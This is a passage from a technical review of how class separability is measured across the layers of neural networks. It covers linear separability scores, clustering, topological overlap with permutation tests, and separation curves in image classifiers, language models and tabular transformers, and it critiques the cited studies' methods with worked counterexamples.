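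$$LS_*=\max_{\omega}\;\frac{\bigl|\{(a,b):\omega\cdot(a-b)>0\}\bigr|}{|A|\,|B|}$$

LS<sub>*</sub> is the area under the ROC curve for the best linear score, which is the share of pairs, with one point from each class, that the score puts in the right order. It can be higher than the accuracy of the best linear classifier, although Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that it never is. Six points on a line are a counterexample, with class A at 1, 2 and 4 and class B at 3, 5 and 6. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so LS<sub>*</sub> is 0.89, but the best threshold gets one of the six points wrong, for an accuracy of 0.83.

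Finding the best direction ω exactly is computationally hard, so Zhang and colleagues plot related measures. The main one takes the lengths of the differences into account:

$$LS_1=\max_{\omega}\;\frac{\bigl|\sum_{a,b}\omega\cdot(a-b)\bigr|}{\sum_{a,b}\bigl|\omega\cdot(a-b)\bigr|}$$

It equals 1 for linearly separable classes. A third measure, LS<sub>2</sub>, uses squares instead of absolute values. Along any one direction with Fisher ratio *F*, LS<sub>2</sub> equals *F*/(1 + *F*) times the number of pairs, so for a fixed sample it ranks representations exactly as *F* does, although Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two measures.

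In the experiments, they don't search for the best direction at all. They use the line through the two class means. This changes what the curves measure. Suppose class A has points at (1, −9) and (1, 11), and class B at (−1, −11) and (−1, 9). The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but along the line through the means LS<sub>1</sub> is only 0.33. Dividing the second coordinate by 100 raises it to 1. A linear layer can therefore raise the plotted value, although Zhang and colleagues prove that linear layers leave the exact measures unchanged. (That proof itself only works for layers that lose no dimensions.)

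However, the exact measure would have been useless here for the same reason as L2. Zhang and colleagues computed their values from 500 or 2,000 images of two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars. There are fewer images than pixel dimensions, so the exact LS<sub>1</sub> would normally already be 1 at the input.

They tracked LS<sub>1</sub> over 100 epochs in eight kinds of network, including ResNet-20, VGG and a vision transformer. It rose along with training accuracy, and the two usually fluctuated at about the same time. Layers closer to the output generally had higher values. In the deep belief network, however, LS<sub>1</sub> fell below its value for the raw images during the first stage of training, which uses no labels, and recovered only once training with labels began. By contrast, Schilling and colleagues had found that the GDV improved over about 30 layers of such a network on MNIST.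 The results may differ because the measures are different, or because digits form visible groups even without labels, which is less true of photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

Zhang and colleagues' theorems about activation functions and network size are weaker support. One gives a condition under which an activation function should move a difference *a* − *b* to the other side of the hyperplane. For a single tanh unit with inputs 3 and 0.66, the condition holds, but the outputs are 0.995 and 0.578, so the difference stays on the same side. The proof drops the higher-order terms of a series expansion, which matter when the inputs are far apart. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that a random layer raises LS<sub>2</sub>. This limit grows with the layer's width, but a higher upper limit doesn't imply that a rise is more likely. Zhang and colleagues concede that they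 could not prove the kind of lower limit they wanted.

### Directional linear separability

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, measure one class at a time. They consider every half-space (all the points on one side of a hyperplane) that contains the whole of a target class A, and count how many points of the competing class B they can't keep out:

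$$s(A,B)=1-\frac{1}{|A|}\,\min_{H\supseteq A}\,|B\cap H|$$

The value is 1 if a hyperplane separates the classes, and it can be negative if the competing class is larger. It also depends on which class is the target. If A is at 1, 2 and 6 on a line and B is at 3, 4 and 5, any half-line that contains all of A also contains all of B, so *s*(*A*, *B*) is 0. A half-line that contains all of B can include just one point of A, the one at 6, so *s*(*B*, *A*) is 0.67. A single outlier can therefore have a large effect, although Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that outliers barely affect.

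Wei and colleagues prove that a linear layer leaves *s* unchanged if it loses no dimensions. But it can move the points to where the activation function will separate them. Suppose class A is at −2 and 2 on a line and class B is at 0, so no threshold separates them. A linear layer with outputs *x* and −*x* turns the points into (−2, 2), (2, −2) and (0, 0), which still lie on one line with B in the middle. ReLU then turns them into (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the sum of the two values is 2 for A and 0 for B.

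Their main theorem generalises this construction to ReLU and the similar smooth functions GELU and SiLU. It gives conditions under which an activation function keeps out every competing point that was already outside and excludes a known number of others. In all 600 tests on artificial data built to meet the conditions, *s* rose to exactly 1. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an activation function can also help when they are not met.

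Wei and colleagues then measured a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on all the training images from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Each of the network's 12 blocks contains a linear layer that increases the number of values, followed by GELU. The table gives the number of classes that their search found to be perfectly separable from the other 199, averaged over five searches.

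| Training | First block, before and after GELU | Second block, before and after GELU | Later blocks, before and after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 65 | 8 and 99 | 16–47 and 101–111 |
| 20 epochs | 6 and 177 | 174 and 177 | 177 and 177 |
| 200 epochs | 7 and 177 | 173 and 177 | 177 and 177 |

In the trained network, the first GELU accounts for almost all of the increase in linear separability. But the search can miss a separating hyperplane, so the counts are minimums, and part of the increase could come from such hyperplanes being easier to find after GELU. The untrained network also shows a large increase. Before GELU, the layer's additional values add no real dimensions because they are all linear functions of its input. GELU is nonlinear and spreads the points into the extra dimensions, which makes them easier to separate even with random weights. All the images are from the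 training set, so the results don't show whether a hyperplane that separates a class would also work for new images.

The count stays at 177 from the third block onwards, at both 20 and 200 epochs. One possible reason is that the dataset contains the same picture under two labels. The two copies would have the same representation at every layer, so training could not separate their classes perfectly.

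### Probes compared with clusters

Classes can be linearly separable without forming clusters. If points fill a square evenly, with cats in the left half and dogs in the right, a linear classifier can separate them without error even though there is no gap between the classes. Diego Doimo compared the two properties in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022 and posted online in 2025.

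Doimo used 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes, 75,000 to train the probes and 15,000 to test them. Doimo found clusters without using the labels, by looking for regions where the points are dense. Doimo then compared the clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the two groupings agree about whether a pair of images belongs together. The index is about 0 when the groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

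In ResNet-152, probe accuracy for the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth and peaked at the end. Clusters formed much more suddenly. Up to layer 142, their match with the classes was close to 0, and on average only 0.1 of an image's 30 nearest neighbours had its label. Over roughly the next nine layers, that share rose to 0.72. The earlier layers had therefore made the classes steadily easier to separate linearly while leaving most neighbourhoods mixed. This is possible because a linear probe can ignore irrelevant directions that still affect distances.

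The performance of the probe for animals and objects levelled off around layer 124. Later layers split two large clusters, one mostly animals and the other mostly objects, into many smaller clusters for individual classes, but the probe could no longer register this change.

The vision transformer allows a more direct comparison because both measures used the same 300 classes. Probe accuracy levelled off around block 18 of 24, while the share of neighbours with the same label rose from about 0.58 there to 0.75 by the end. The last blocks thus brought images of the same class closer together with little change in probe accuracy.

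A cluster score can fall without the classes mixing. In ResNet-152, the match between clusters and the animal–object division rose to 0.22, then dropped to about 0 because the index penalises splitting animals into many species. In VGG19, the score dropped at a max-pooling layer because two large clusters moved so close together that the method counted them as one, although their images had not mixed.

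All these photographs came from the ImageNet training set. The probes were not trained on the 15,000 test images, but any network trained on that set was, so both the accuracies and the neighbourhood scores are probably higher than they would be for new photographs.

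## Topological overlap between classes and tests of change between layers

A class can form one cluster at one layer and nine at another without any change in probe accuracy or nearest-neighbour error. Topology, the study of properties that stretching and bending do not change, can describe such differences by counting the pieces and holes in each class.

### Pieces and holes at a chosen distance

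The first three Betti numbers of a shape are β₀, the number of separate pieces; β₁, the number of holes that a loop can go around; and β₂, the number of enclosed cavities. A disc has one piece and no holes, a ring has one piece and one hole, and a hollow sphere has one piece and one cavity.

A sample of images is only a set of points, so researchers choose a distance, link any two points no further apart than that, and fill in every triangle whose corners are all linked. For example, if 12 points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 0.52 apart. If the chosen distance is smaller than 0.52, the points remain 12 separate pieces. From 0.52, they form a single ring with a hole. At 1.73, the links are long enough for triangles to cover the centre, and the hole disappears.

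Persistent homology records the distance at which each piece or hole appears and disappears. A hole that lasts from 0.52 to 1.73 probably belongs to the underlying shape, while one that lasts from 0.52 to 0.55 may be a sampling artifact.

### Fewer pieces and holes in deeper layers

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked the Betti numbers of a class from layer to layer. They built three artificial two-class datasets with known shapes: nine discs that fill the holes in a larger disc, nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. They trained fully connected networks with four to ten layers, at least 30 for each design, until the networks made no mistakes on the training points and almost none on new ones.

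The Betti numbers nearly always fell to the minimum of one piece and no holes. They fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero) and slowest with tanh, which sometimes raised them. The loops in the interlocked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, the Betti numbers fell mostly in the last layers.

Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference between activation functions by whether they can merge points. ReLU maps many inputs to zero, so it can collapse separate pieces into one. Tanh maps different inputs to different outputs, so it can't merge points in exact arithmetic, and they attribute its effect to rounding errors.

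But the measured number of pieces can fall without any rounding. On the disc dataset, they linked each point to its 14 nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of links. Suppose one piece of a class has 21 evenly spaced points from 3 to 4 on a line, and another has 21 from 6 to 7. Each point's 14 nearest neighbours are all in its own piece. After tanh, the point that was at 4 is only 0.00066 from the other piece, and just six points of its own piece are closer than that, so its other eight neighbours are in the other piece. The count therefore falls from two to one, although no points have merged.

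The result also depends on the chosen distance. Naitzat and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to distinguish one MNIST digit from the others. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the digit 0 at three distance settings.

| Activation | Distance setting | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 145 | 9 |
| Tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
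| Tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a setting of 1.5, the tanh network greatly simplifies the digit. At 3.5, the digit starts out as simple as possible and ends up slightly more complicated. For the artificial data, the setting could be chosen to give the correct Betti numbers at the input, but nobody knows the correct numbers for handwritten zeros.

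Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, avoided choosing one distance by combining the features at all distances into a single number, giving more weight to features that persist over a wider range of distances. They trained 100 ReLU networks on a version of the disc dataset and found that this number did not fall at every layer and tended to rise with training. They say this contradicts the earlier result, but the two measures differ. Wheeler and colleagues followed the holes in the surrounding class and rescaled each layer so that its largest distance was 1. A hole that widens relative to the rest of the class raises their number but does not change a Betti number.

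The depth at which the pieces merge also depends on what else the network has to do. Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, compared ordinary networks with predictive coding networks, which can also run backwards to reconstruct an input from a label. On the disc dataset, with eight hidden layers and equal accuracy, the predictive coding networks merged the discs 3.6 layers later on average. (The measure of timing ignores temporary rises, so it can't detect the kind of increase that Wheeler and colleagues reported.)

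### Measuring the overlap between classes

The Betti numbers of one class don't show where the other classes are. Two discs have the same Betti numbers whether they coincide or lie far apart. Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mixup Barcodes*, therefore measured overlap by how much sooner the pieces and holes of one class disappear when the points of another are added. In a five-layer network, this overlap fell quickly during training for three MNIST digits but stayed much higher for three CIFAR-10 classes. Wagner and colleagues had no test of whether a change in overlap was larger than expected by chance.

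*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) adds such tests to a measure that is faster to compute. The measure, which Kawamura, Majhi and Mitra (2026) define in *The Intersection Euler Characteristic Profile*, starts by drawing a ball of radius *r* around every point, so that each class becomes a region. It then describes the part that the two regions share by its Euler characteristic:

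$$\chi=\beta_0-\beta_1+\beta_2-\dots$$

Plotting χ against *r* shows the scales at which the classes overlap. The area between this curve and zero, for *r* up to half the median distance between points, gives the total overlap. Dividing this area by the average area for randomly reassigned labels gives the interaction quotient, which is about 1 for thoroughly mixed classes and near 0 for separate ones.

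For example, suppose class A lies at 0 and 1 on a line and class B at 10 and 11. The median distance is 9.5, so *r* runs from 0 to 4.75. The two regions first touch at *r* = 4.5 and share one piece from then on, so the area is 0.25. The two other ways to split the points into pairs give areas of 8.75 and 8.5. The average of all three is 5.83, so the quotient is 0.25/5.83, or 0.04.

The Euler characteristic, χ, can miss an overlap. If the shared region is a ring, its one piece and one hole cancel, and χ is zero, as it would be with no overlap. The paper therefore also checks whether χ stays at zero just after the regions first touch, which never happened in 52,650 measurements.

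### What the tests assume

The paper tests whether two classes are separated at one layer with a permutation test on their overlap, using 199 shuffles of the labels. The test is exact, so its rate of false positives never exceeds the stated level, whatever the sample size or the shape of the classes. It assumes only that every assignment of labels would be equally likely if the classes had the same distribution. Two classes can still overlap a lot when the result is significant, since pairs that passed had quotients from 0.05 to 0.9.

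A claim that one layer or epoch separates the classes better than another needs a different test. The paper divides the images into eight groups, measures each group under both conditions and takes the eight differences. If the conditions are interchangeable, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. All eight differences have the same sign in only two of the 256 possible combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. Unlike Waagen and colleagues' unpaired tests, this test compares each pair of classes with itself under the two conditions. But all eight groups pass through the same trained network, so a significant result applies to that network and not necessarily to another training run.

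This paired test requires a statistic that does not depend on the scale of the activations. If training multiplies every activation by 20, the area in the four-point example rises from 0.25 to 5, although the points' arrangement is unchanged. The paper's first analysis mistakenly used the raw area for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and reported a significant increase in overlap in all 1,125 tests of the first epoch because the representations were spreading out. Dividing the area by the largest radius solved the problem.

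### Changes between layers and between epochs

In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the average quotient over the 45 pairs of classes was 0.72 after the initial convolution and 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18 after the three stages that follow. By this measure, most of the separation occurs in the last stage. The paper tests each stage against random labels but reports paired tests only between epochs and between differently trained networks, so it doesn't directly test the drop from one stage to the next.

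The comparison across epochs covered five ResNet-20 networks over 80 epochs, with 12,375 paired tests. With the corrected statistic, 2,707 changes were significant, of which 2,026 were decreases in overlap. These totals count the last stage twice because its output is also the network's penultimate representation. Nearly two thirds of the significant changes came in the first eight epochs. Over the whole run, the average quotient fell from 0.78 to 0.16 at the last stage, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 at the output of the initial convolution.

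The paper limits the expected share of false positives to 5 per cent within each set of 45 class pairs, but this relies on an unproven assumption about how the 45 results depend on one another. A stricter correction without that assumption keeps only 254 changes, all from the first epoch, partly because eight groups can't produce a p-value below 0.008. The evidence is therefore much stronger for early separation than for a smaller, later wave of decreases that seemed to follow reductions in the learning rate.

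When a ResNet-20 memorised random labels, the quotient for its training images stayed near 1 until the last stage, where it fell to 0.26. This agrees with Stephenson and colleagues' finding that memorisation appears in later layers. But overlap depends on distances, so a linear classifier could have separated the labels at an earlier layer, as in Waagen and colleagues' network.

The paper also compared 96 networks with different training settings. Training on randomly shifted and mirrored images lowered the last-stage quotient for 44 of the 45 pairs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the area of overlap in 1,743 of 2,160 tests. The quotient still rose for 32 pairs because the overlap expected by chance shrank more. Accuracy still improved by 3.3 percentage points, so better accuracy doesn't require a lower quotient.

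The same method can measure the region that three classes share. In three image networks, the quotient for three classes was no higher than the largest quotient among their pairs in 97 per cent of cases. However, the figure was 83 per cent even for data without any class structure, because the comparison is with the largest of three numbers. The size of the difference is more informative. The three-class quotient was typically 0.63 times the largest pair quotient, compared with over 0.9 for unstructured data. Using the three-class quotient alongside the pair quotients did not improve predictions of which classes a network confuses.

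### Scale, computation and choice of distance

The full curve shows at what distance classes begin to overlap, which a single score can't. After the initial convolution of the ResNet-56, the first two classes meet at a radius of 0.007, and the ten classes don't all share a region until the radius reaches 0.069. At the last stage, the corresponding radii are 0.09 and 1.85. The raw radii aren't comparable between layers, but the ratio of the larger to the smaller is, and it rises from about 10 to about 20.

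A test against chance doesn't require topology, however. The paper reports the same paired tests on the share of each point's five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class, which is close to N3. There were 3,456 significant changes, with much the same timing. This share was slightly better than the quotient at ranking pairs of MNIST digits by how often a classifier confuses them, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.83. Neighbour-based measures also have no units to begin with. Researchers who only want to know when or where two classes separate could therefore test N3 in this way with much less computation.

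Computing one overlap curve for two classes of 200 images takes 3.7 seconds, compared with 31.7 seconds for a mixup barcode. The test against random labels repeats much of this work each time the labels are shuffled. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of dimensions, and seven dimensions were already infeasible with 400 points. The paper therefore first reduces each layer to the five directions in which the points vary most.

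This reduction can only bring points closer together. Regions that are apart in five dimensions are therefore apart in the full representation, but regions that overlap in five dimensions may not overlap in the full one. The quotients in early layers could be high partly because some differences between classes lie outside the five directions. Repeating the measurements with three, four and six dimensions gave the same pattern across layers, but even six is a tiny fraction of the thousands in an early convolutional layer.

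The problem is worse in wide networks. In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the radius at which two classes first met was 8 to 26 per cent as large in five dimensions as in the full space.

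## Class separability in transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, raise problems for layer curves that image classifiers don't. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token instead of one per input. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that was already there:

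$$h_{l+1}=h_l+r_l$$

Here *h<sub>l</sub>* is a token's vector at layer *l*, and *r<sub>l</sub>* is everything the layer adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. As in residual image networks, the next layer receives this sum, so a separability curve should normally use *h* rather than *r*.

The difference between two class centres is also a running sum. If one layer adds a difference between positive and negative sentences, that difference stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. Information unrelated to the classes accumulates in the same way.

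A language model's only fixed classes are the tokens it can predict. To find out which layers separate correct from incorrect answers, researchers have to supply labelled examples.

### Which token represents the text

He and Su found that their equi-separation law, under which every layer improves separation by the same factor, does not appear in BERT. They fine-tuned the pretrained model to distinguish positive from negative sentences, using 500 of each from the SST-2 dataset. They then computed separation fuzziness from the vector of a marker that BERT places before every sentence, and again from the average over all tokens. Neither curve was straight, and the plot's scale covers six powers of ten for the marker and three for the average.

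He and Su suggest that the layers of a language model learn features of tokens rather than of whole sentences. Another possible explanation is that BERT learned most of its weights on a different task. Further training on 1,000 sentences may have changed mainly the last layers, whereas every layer of the image classifiers had been trained on the plotted classes from the start. Training a transformer of the same size from scratch on sentence labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

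The marker has the same vector in every sentence at the input, before the first layer, so it can't separate any classes. He and Su therefore leave the input out of their curve. Liu and Wu include it in their GDV curve for four grammatical constructions, so some improvement after it is guaranteed. They also probed the verb and the object, whose vectors already differ between sentences at the input. Every sentence in one of their classes contains the word "way", so a probe at that word could recognise the class before the first layer. A probe at the marker could do so only after attention has carried the information there.

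In GPT-style models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so researchers often use the last token to represent the whole text. If one class of texts ends in full stops and the other in question marks, the classes are perfectly separable at the input simply because their last tokens differ. Kisako and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison of language and arithmetic by ending most of their texts with a question mark.

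### Labels can reverse the curve

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, replaced sentence labels with the token that comes next. They gave each token its number in the model's vocabulary and fitted a linear function that predicts this number from the vector at layer *l*. Their measure is the share of the variance that the function fails to explain:

$$PR_l=\frac{\sum (x-\hat x_l)^2}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2}$$

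where *x* is the number of the next token, $\hat x_l$ the prediction and $\bar x$ the average. Lower values mean better prediction. In GPT, Llama, Mistral and several other families, the logarithm of this measure fell almost in a straight line with depth, with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997.

The straight line is weaker evidence here than in the image classifiers that every layer multiplies the measure by the same factor. In GPT-1 that factor is about 0.993, so the measure falls by only 7 per cent over the 11 steps between its 12 layers. Over such a small range, multiplying by a constant factor and subtracting a constant amount give nearly the same line. The vocabulary numbers are also arbitrary, and renumbering the tokens would change the curve without changing any of the model's predictions.

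Comparing labels is more informative. When He and Su used the same vectors to predict the current token instead of the next one, the unexplained share rose with depth. Whether the layers appear to get better or worse therefore depends on which token is the label. BERT was trained to predict masked words rather than the next token, and it showed a straight line, though a noisy one, only for masked words. This fits the earlier suggestion that BERT's layers learn about tokens, although the measure changed as well as the labels. T5, another language model, showed no straight line even on its own training task.

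### Distance between correct and incorrect answers

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used correctness as the class label. They studied three language models, with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. For each model, they sampled 32 solutions to every problem in two collections of competition mathematics, checked the answers with a rule-based program, and randomly selected 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions.

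One marker opens the reasoning and another closes it. At each layer, Liang and colleagues subtracted the vector at the opening marker from the vector at the closing one, to remove the influence of the prompt and keep what the reasoning had changed. If $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_B$ are the averages of these differences for correct and incorrect solutions, their curve is the raw distance between the two centres:

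$$d_l=\lVert \bar v_A^{(l)}-\bar v_B^{(l)}\rVert$$

The distance tended to grow with depth and typically peaked in the final layers. Liang and colleagues conclude that deeper layers contain clearer and more separable signals of correctness.

Part of this rise comes from the procedure, because each marker has the same input vector in every solution and the distance is therefore exactly zero before the first layer. The distance also depends on the scale of the vectors. If each of 32 layers multiplied every vector by 1.1, the distance would grow 21-fold without making any solution easier to classify. Many language models rescale a vector before each layer processes it, so a change in overall size may not affect the next layer.

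Two-dimensional projections of single layers are better evidence because they show the spread of the solutions as well as the centres. In Liang and colleagues' projections, correct and incorrect solutions largely overlapped in the early layers and formed compact clusters in the final ones. Their classifier, which assigns a new solution to the closer centre, correctly classified 80.9 per cent of the smallest model's solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But it averages the distances over all layers, which gives more weight to layers with large vectors, so its accuracy doesn't show which layers best separate correct from incorrect solutions.

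The labels may also reflect problem difficulty. Models solve easy problems more often than hard ones, so the two centres could differ partly because correct solutions tend to belong to easier problems. A second test avoids this by ranking 64 solutions to the same problem. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote among the 16 solutions closest to the correct centre raised the smallest model's accuracy from 56.7 to 70.0 per cent, a gain of four problems out of 30. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the same method left this model's accuracy unchanged at 44.4 per cent.

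### Dividing by the spread within classes

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that raw distance is misleading when the spread of the points changes from layer to layer. Henry therefore divides it by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l)=\frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(l)}-\bar h_B^{(l)}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)}+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

The covariance matrices Σ<sub>A</sub> and Σ<sub>B</sub> describe the spread of each class, and each trace is the sum of that class's variances over all coordinates. For two classes of equal size, *S* equals 2/√*C*, where *C* is the trace ratio used in the theory of deep linear networks.

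Suppose that at layer 10 the class centres are 6 apart and the variance within each class, summed over coordinates, is 9. If the network has doubled every value by layer 20, the distance is 12 and the summed variance is 36. The normalised separation *S*, which is the distance divided by the square root of the summed variance, is therefore 2 at both layers (6/3 and 12/6), although the raw distance has doubled.

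Now suppose that by layer 30 the variance of the tenth coordinate has grown to 540, for reasons unrelated to the classes, while the other coordinates are unchanged. The last column of the table assumes independent, bell-shaped coordinates.

| Layer | Raw distance | Summed variance within classes | *S* | *S* after standardising each coordinate | Lowest linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.13% |
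| 20 | 12 | 36 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.13% |
| 30 | 12 | 576 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13% |

*S* falls by three quarters at layer 30, but a linear classifier can ignore the tenth coordinate and do as well as before. *S* divides by the spread in all directions rather than the spread along the direction that separates the classes, so two layers with the same *S* can differ in how well a classifier could separate the classes. Henry acknowledges this limitation.

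This matters in language models because a few coordinates often vary far more than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of coordinates, with high variance and averages far from zero, dominated the cosine similarity between word vectors. Standardising every coordinate, as the GDV does, is one remedy, and it makes *S* constant in the example.

Standardising doesn't help much if the dominant direction is a mixture of many coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* also describes removing the directions of largest variance, about one for every 100 dimensions. That could remove the class difference if the classes differ along one of those directions.

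### Where the peaks fall

Henry computed *S* in 35 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using the last token of each text. The classes came from 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each of seven concepts, such as negation, sentiment and credibility. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the main peak was at layer 13 for negation, between layers 21 and 25 for five other concepts, and at layer 45 for credibility. These depths range from 27 to 94 per cent of the network, so no single layer of GPT-2-XL separates all seven concepts best.

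If an early layer adds a class difference and later layers add only unrelated information, *S* falls even though the difference is still there. The peak in *S* then marks the layer where the class difference is largest relative to everything else in the stream, which is not necessarily the layer where the concept is easiest to detect.

Many curves also have more than one peak. In GPT-2-XL, the curve for negation has a second peak at layer 19 that scores almost the same as the first on a combination of height, width and other properties. A small change in the scoring could therefore move the main peak from 27 to 40 per cent of the network's depth.

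The scoring also affects comparisons between models. Henry predicted that concepts would peak in a similar order in different networks. The test used 29 models and a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.05 when the main peak was the one with the highest combined score, and 0.43 when it was the tallest. The first version of the work reported 0.47, but Henry could not reproduce that figure and now rates the prediction as unsupported. None of the framework's seven predictions was confirmed.

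The peaks also depend on the choice of texts. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the original pairs. When Henry repeated the analysis in four models with texts from 14 generators, the peaks shifted by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, which would be four or five layers in GPT-2-XL. Many of the moral valence pairs contrast good with bad conduct instead of moral with morally neutral content, so the curve describes a different distinction from the one its name suggests.

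Henry did not systematically test other token positions but cites evidence that they matter. One study found that models represented harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token after the instruction. A separability curve measured at only one of these positions could miss the concept represented at the other, or show that concept peaking at the wrong depth.

### A Fisher ratio in models for tables

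Some transformers, called tabular foundation models, take table rows with known labels and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied one of these models, TabPFN-3, on 272 classification datasets. They measured each row's 512-number vector after each of 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

The Fisher ratio measured in TabPFN-3 and four related models is one over the trace ratio, so higher values mean better separation. For two classes of equal size, *S* is twice the square root of the Fisher ratio. Dominant coordinates can distort both measures in the same way. In TabPFN-3, the Fisher ratio at the last layer was on average 2.53 times that at the first. It also generally rose with depth in the four related models, though by different amounts and at different layers.

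Gong and colleagues also measured how much closer each row's vector was to one class than to any other. For 105 datasets with more than two classes, they calculated the vector's cosine similarity to the average vector of each class and subtracted the second-highest similarity from the highest. The table compares this margin with classification accuracy on 72 datasets, measured both by applying the model's own output stage at each layer and by fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer.

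| Layer | Margin between the two closest classes | Accuracy, model's own output stage | Accuracy, classifier fitted to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.125 | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| 13 | 0.104 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| 17 | 0.129 | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| 23 | 0.247 | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The margin nearly doubles from layer 17 to layer 23, while the fitted classifiers improve by less than one percentage point. They had already reached 82.2 per cent at layer 2. The last layers therefore move the classes much further apart in angle but make them only slightly easier to separate linearly. This resembles the late clustering in the vision transformer, which occurred after probe accuracy had levelled off.

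Depth also seems to contribute less when a classifier is fitted to each layer. From layer 2 to layer 23, accuracy rose by 7.0 points with the model's own output stage but by only 3.4 points with the fitted classifiers. The output stage learned to work with the last layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers store in a different form. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more extreme case in two language models with 32 billion parameters. At layer 1, a fitted linear map ranked the final token first, out of roughly 100,000 possibilities, about 20 per cent of the time, while the model's own output stage almost never did.

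Measuring what a layer adds instead of the running sum can reverse the trend. Gong and colleagues fitted probes to the information that attention gathers from the labelled rows at each layer. On the 105 datasets, the probes' accuracy rose from 46.0 per cent at layer 0 to 71.8 per cent at layer 2, then fell to 60.0 per cent at layer 23. Classifiers fitted to the full vectors improved from layer 2 to layer 23.

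Gong and colleagues then replaced the trained model's sequence of layers with repeated applications of a single layer. The Fisher ratio ended at 0.84 times its starting value instead of 2.53 times. Accuracy on ten datasets fell by 8.8 points on average. The largest drop was 31.2 points, but accuracy rose slightly on one dataset.

They also kept all the layers and changed only their order, on 60 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 80.6 per cent to 65.0 per cent with a shuffled order and 68.2 per cent with a reversed one. The original order was more accurate on 58 and 56 of the datasets, respectively. (The reported p-values are what one would expect from about 30 datasets, not 60, so there may be an error in the statistics, but the effect is large either way.)

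These results show that the layers are not interchangeable in the trained model, but they don't establish that the rise in the Fisher ratio causes the accuracy. A layer can fail for many reasons when its input is unlike any it received in training. A network trained from the start to reuse one layer might separate the classes just as well.

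## Adding, removing and retraining layers to test what the curves say

A layer curve is correlational evidence: it shows where class separability changes in one trained network, but not what would happen if the network had fewer or different layers. Claims about a layer's role imply predictions about such changes. If a flat stretch of the curve means that its layers are redundant, a network without them should be about as accurate. If a falling GDV makes a network accurate, training that lowers the GDV further should raise accuracy. He and Su's frozen training was a test of this kind, although it changed more than the shape of the network's curve.

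### Reading a depth off the curve

Schilling and colleagues would end a network where the GDV stops falling rapidly, whereas He and Su compare networks of different depths and pick the one with the lowest separation fuzziness at the end.

| Dataset | Last layer of rapid GDV fall | Depth with the lowest final fuzziness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12 |

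Both sets of depths describe the networks they came from. Schilling and colleagues' main results don't compare the accuracy of networks that stop at the recommended layer with that of deeper ones. He and Su measured fuzziness on the training images, which a network can separate well while still failing on new ones. They support their depths by noting that harder datasets need more layers, but this is weak evidence because three unrelated depths would fall in the right order one time in six.

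Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, did test their measure on networks of several depths. At each layer, they average the representations of each class's training images and assign every training image to the class with the closest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which the share of wrong assignments is no larger than a chosen limit ε:

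$$\text{effective depth}=\min\{\,i:\ \text{error}_i\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The boundary between any two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their averages, so classes that this test separates without error are also linearly separable. A linear probe may separate them at an earlier layer.

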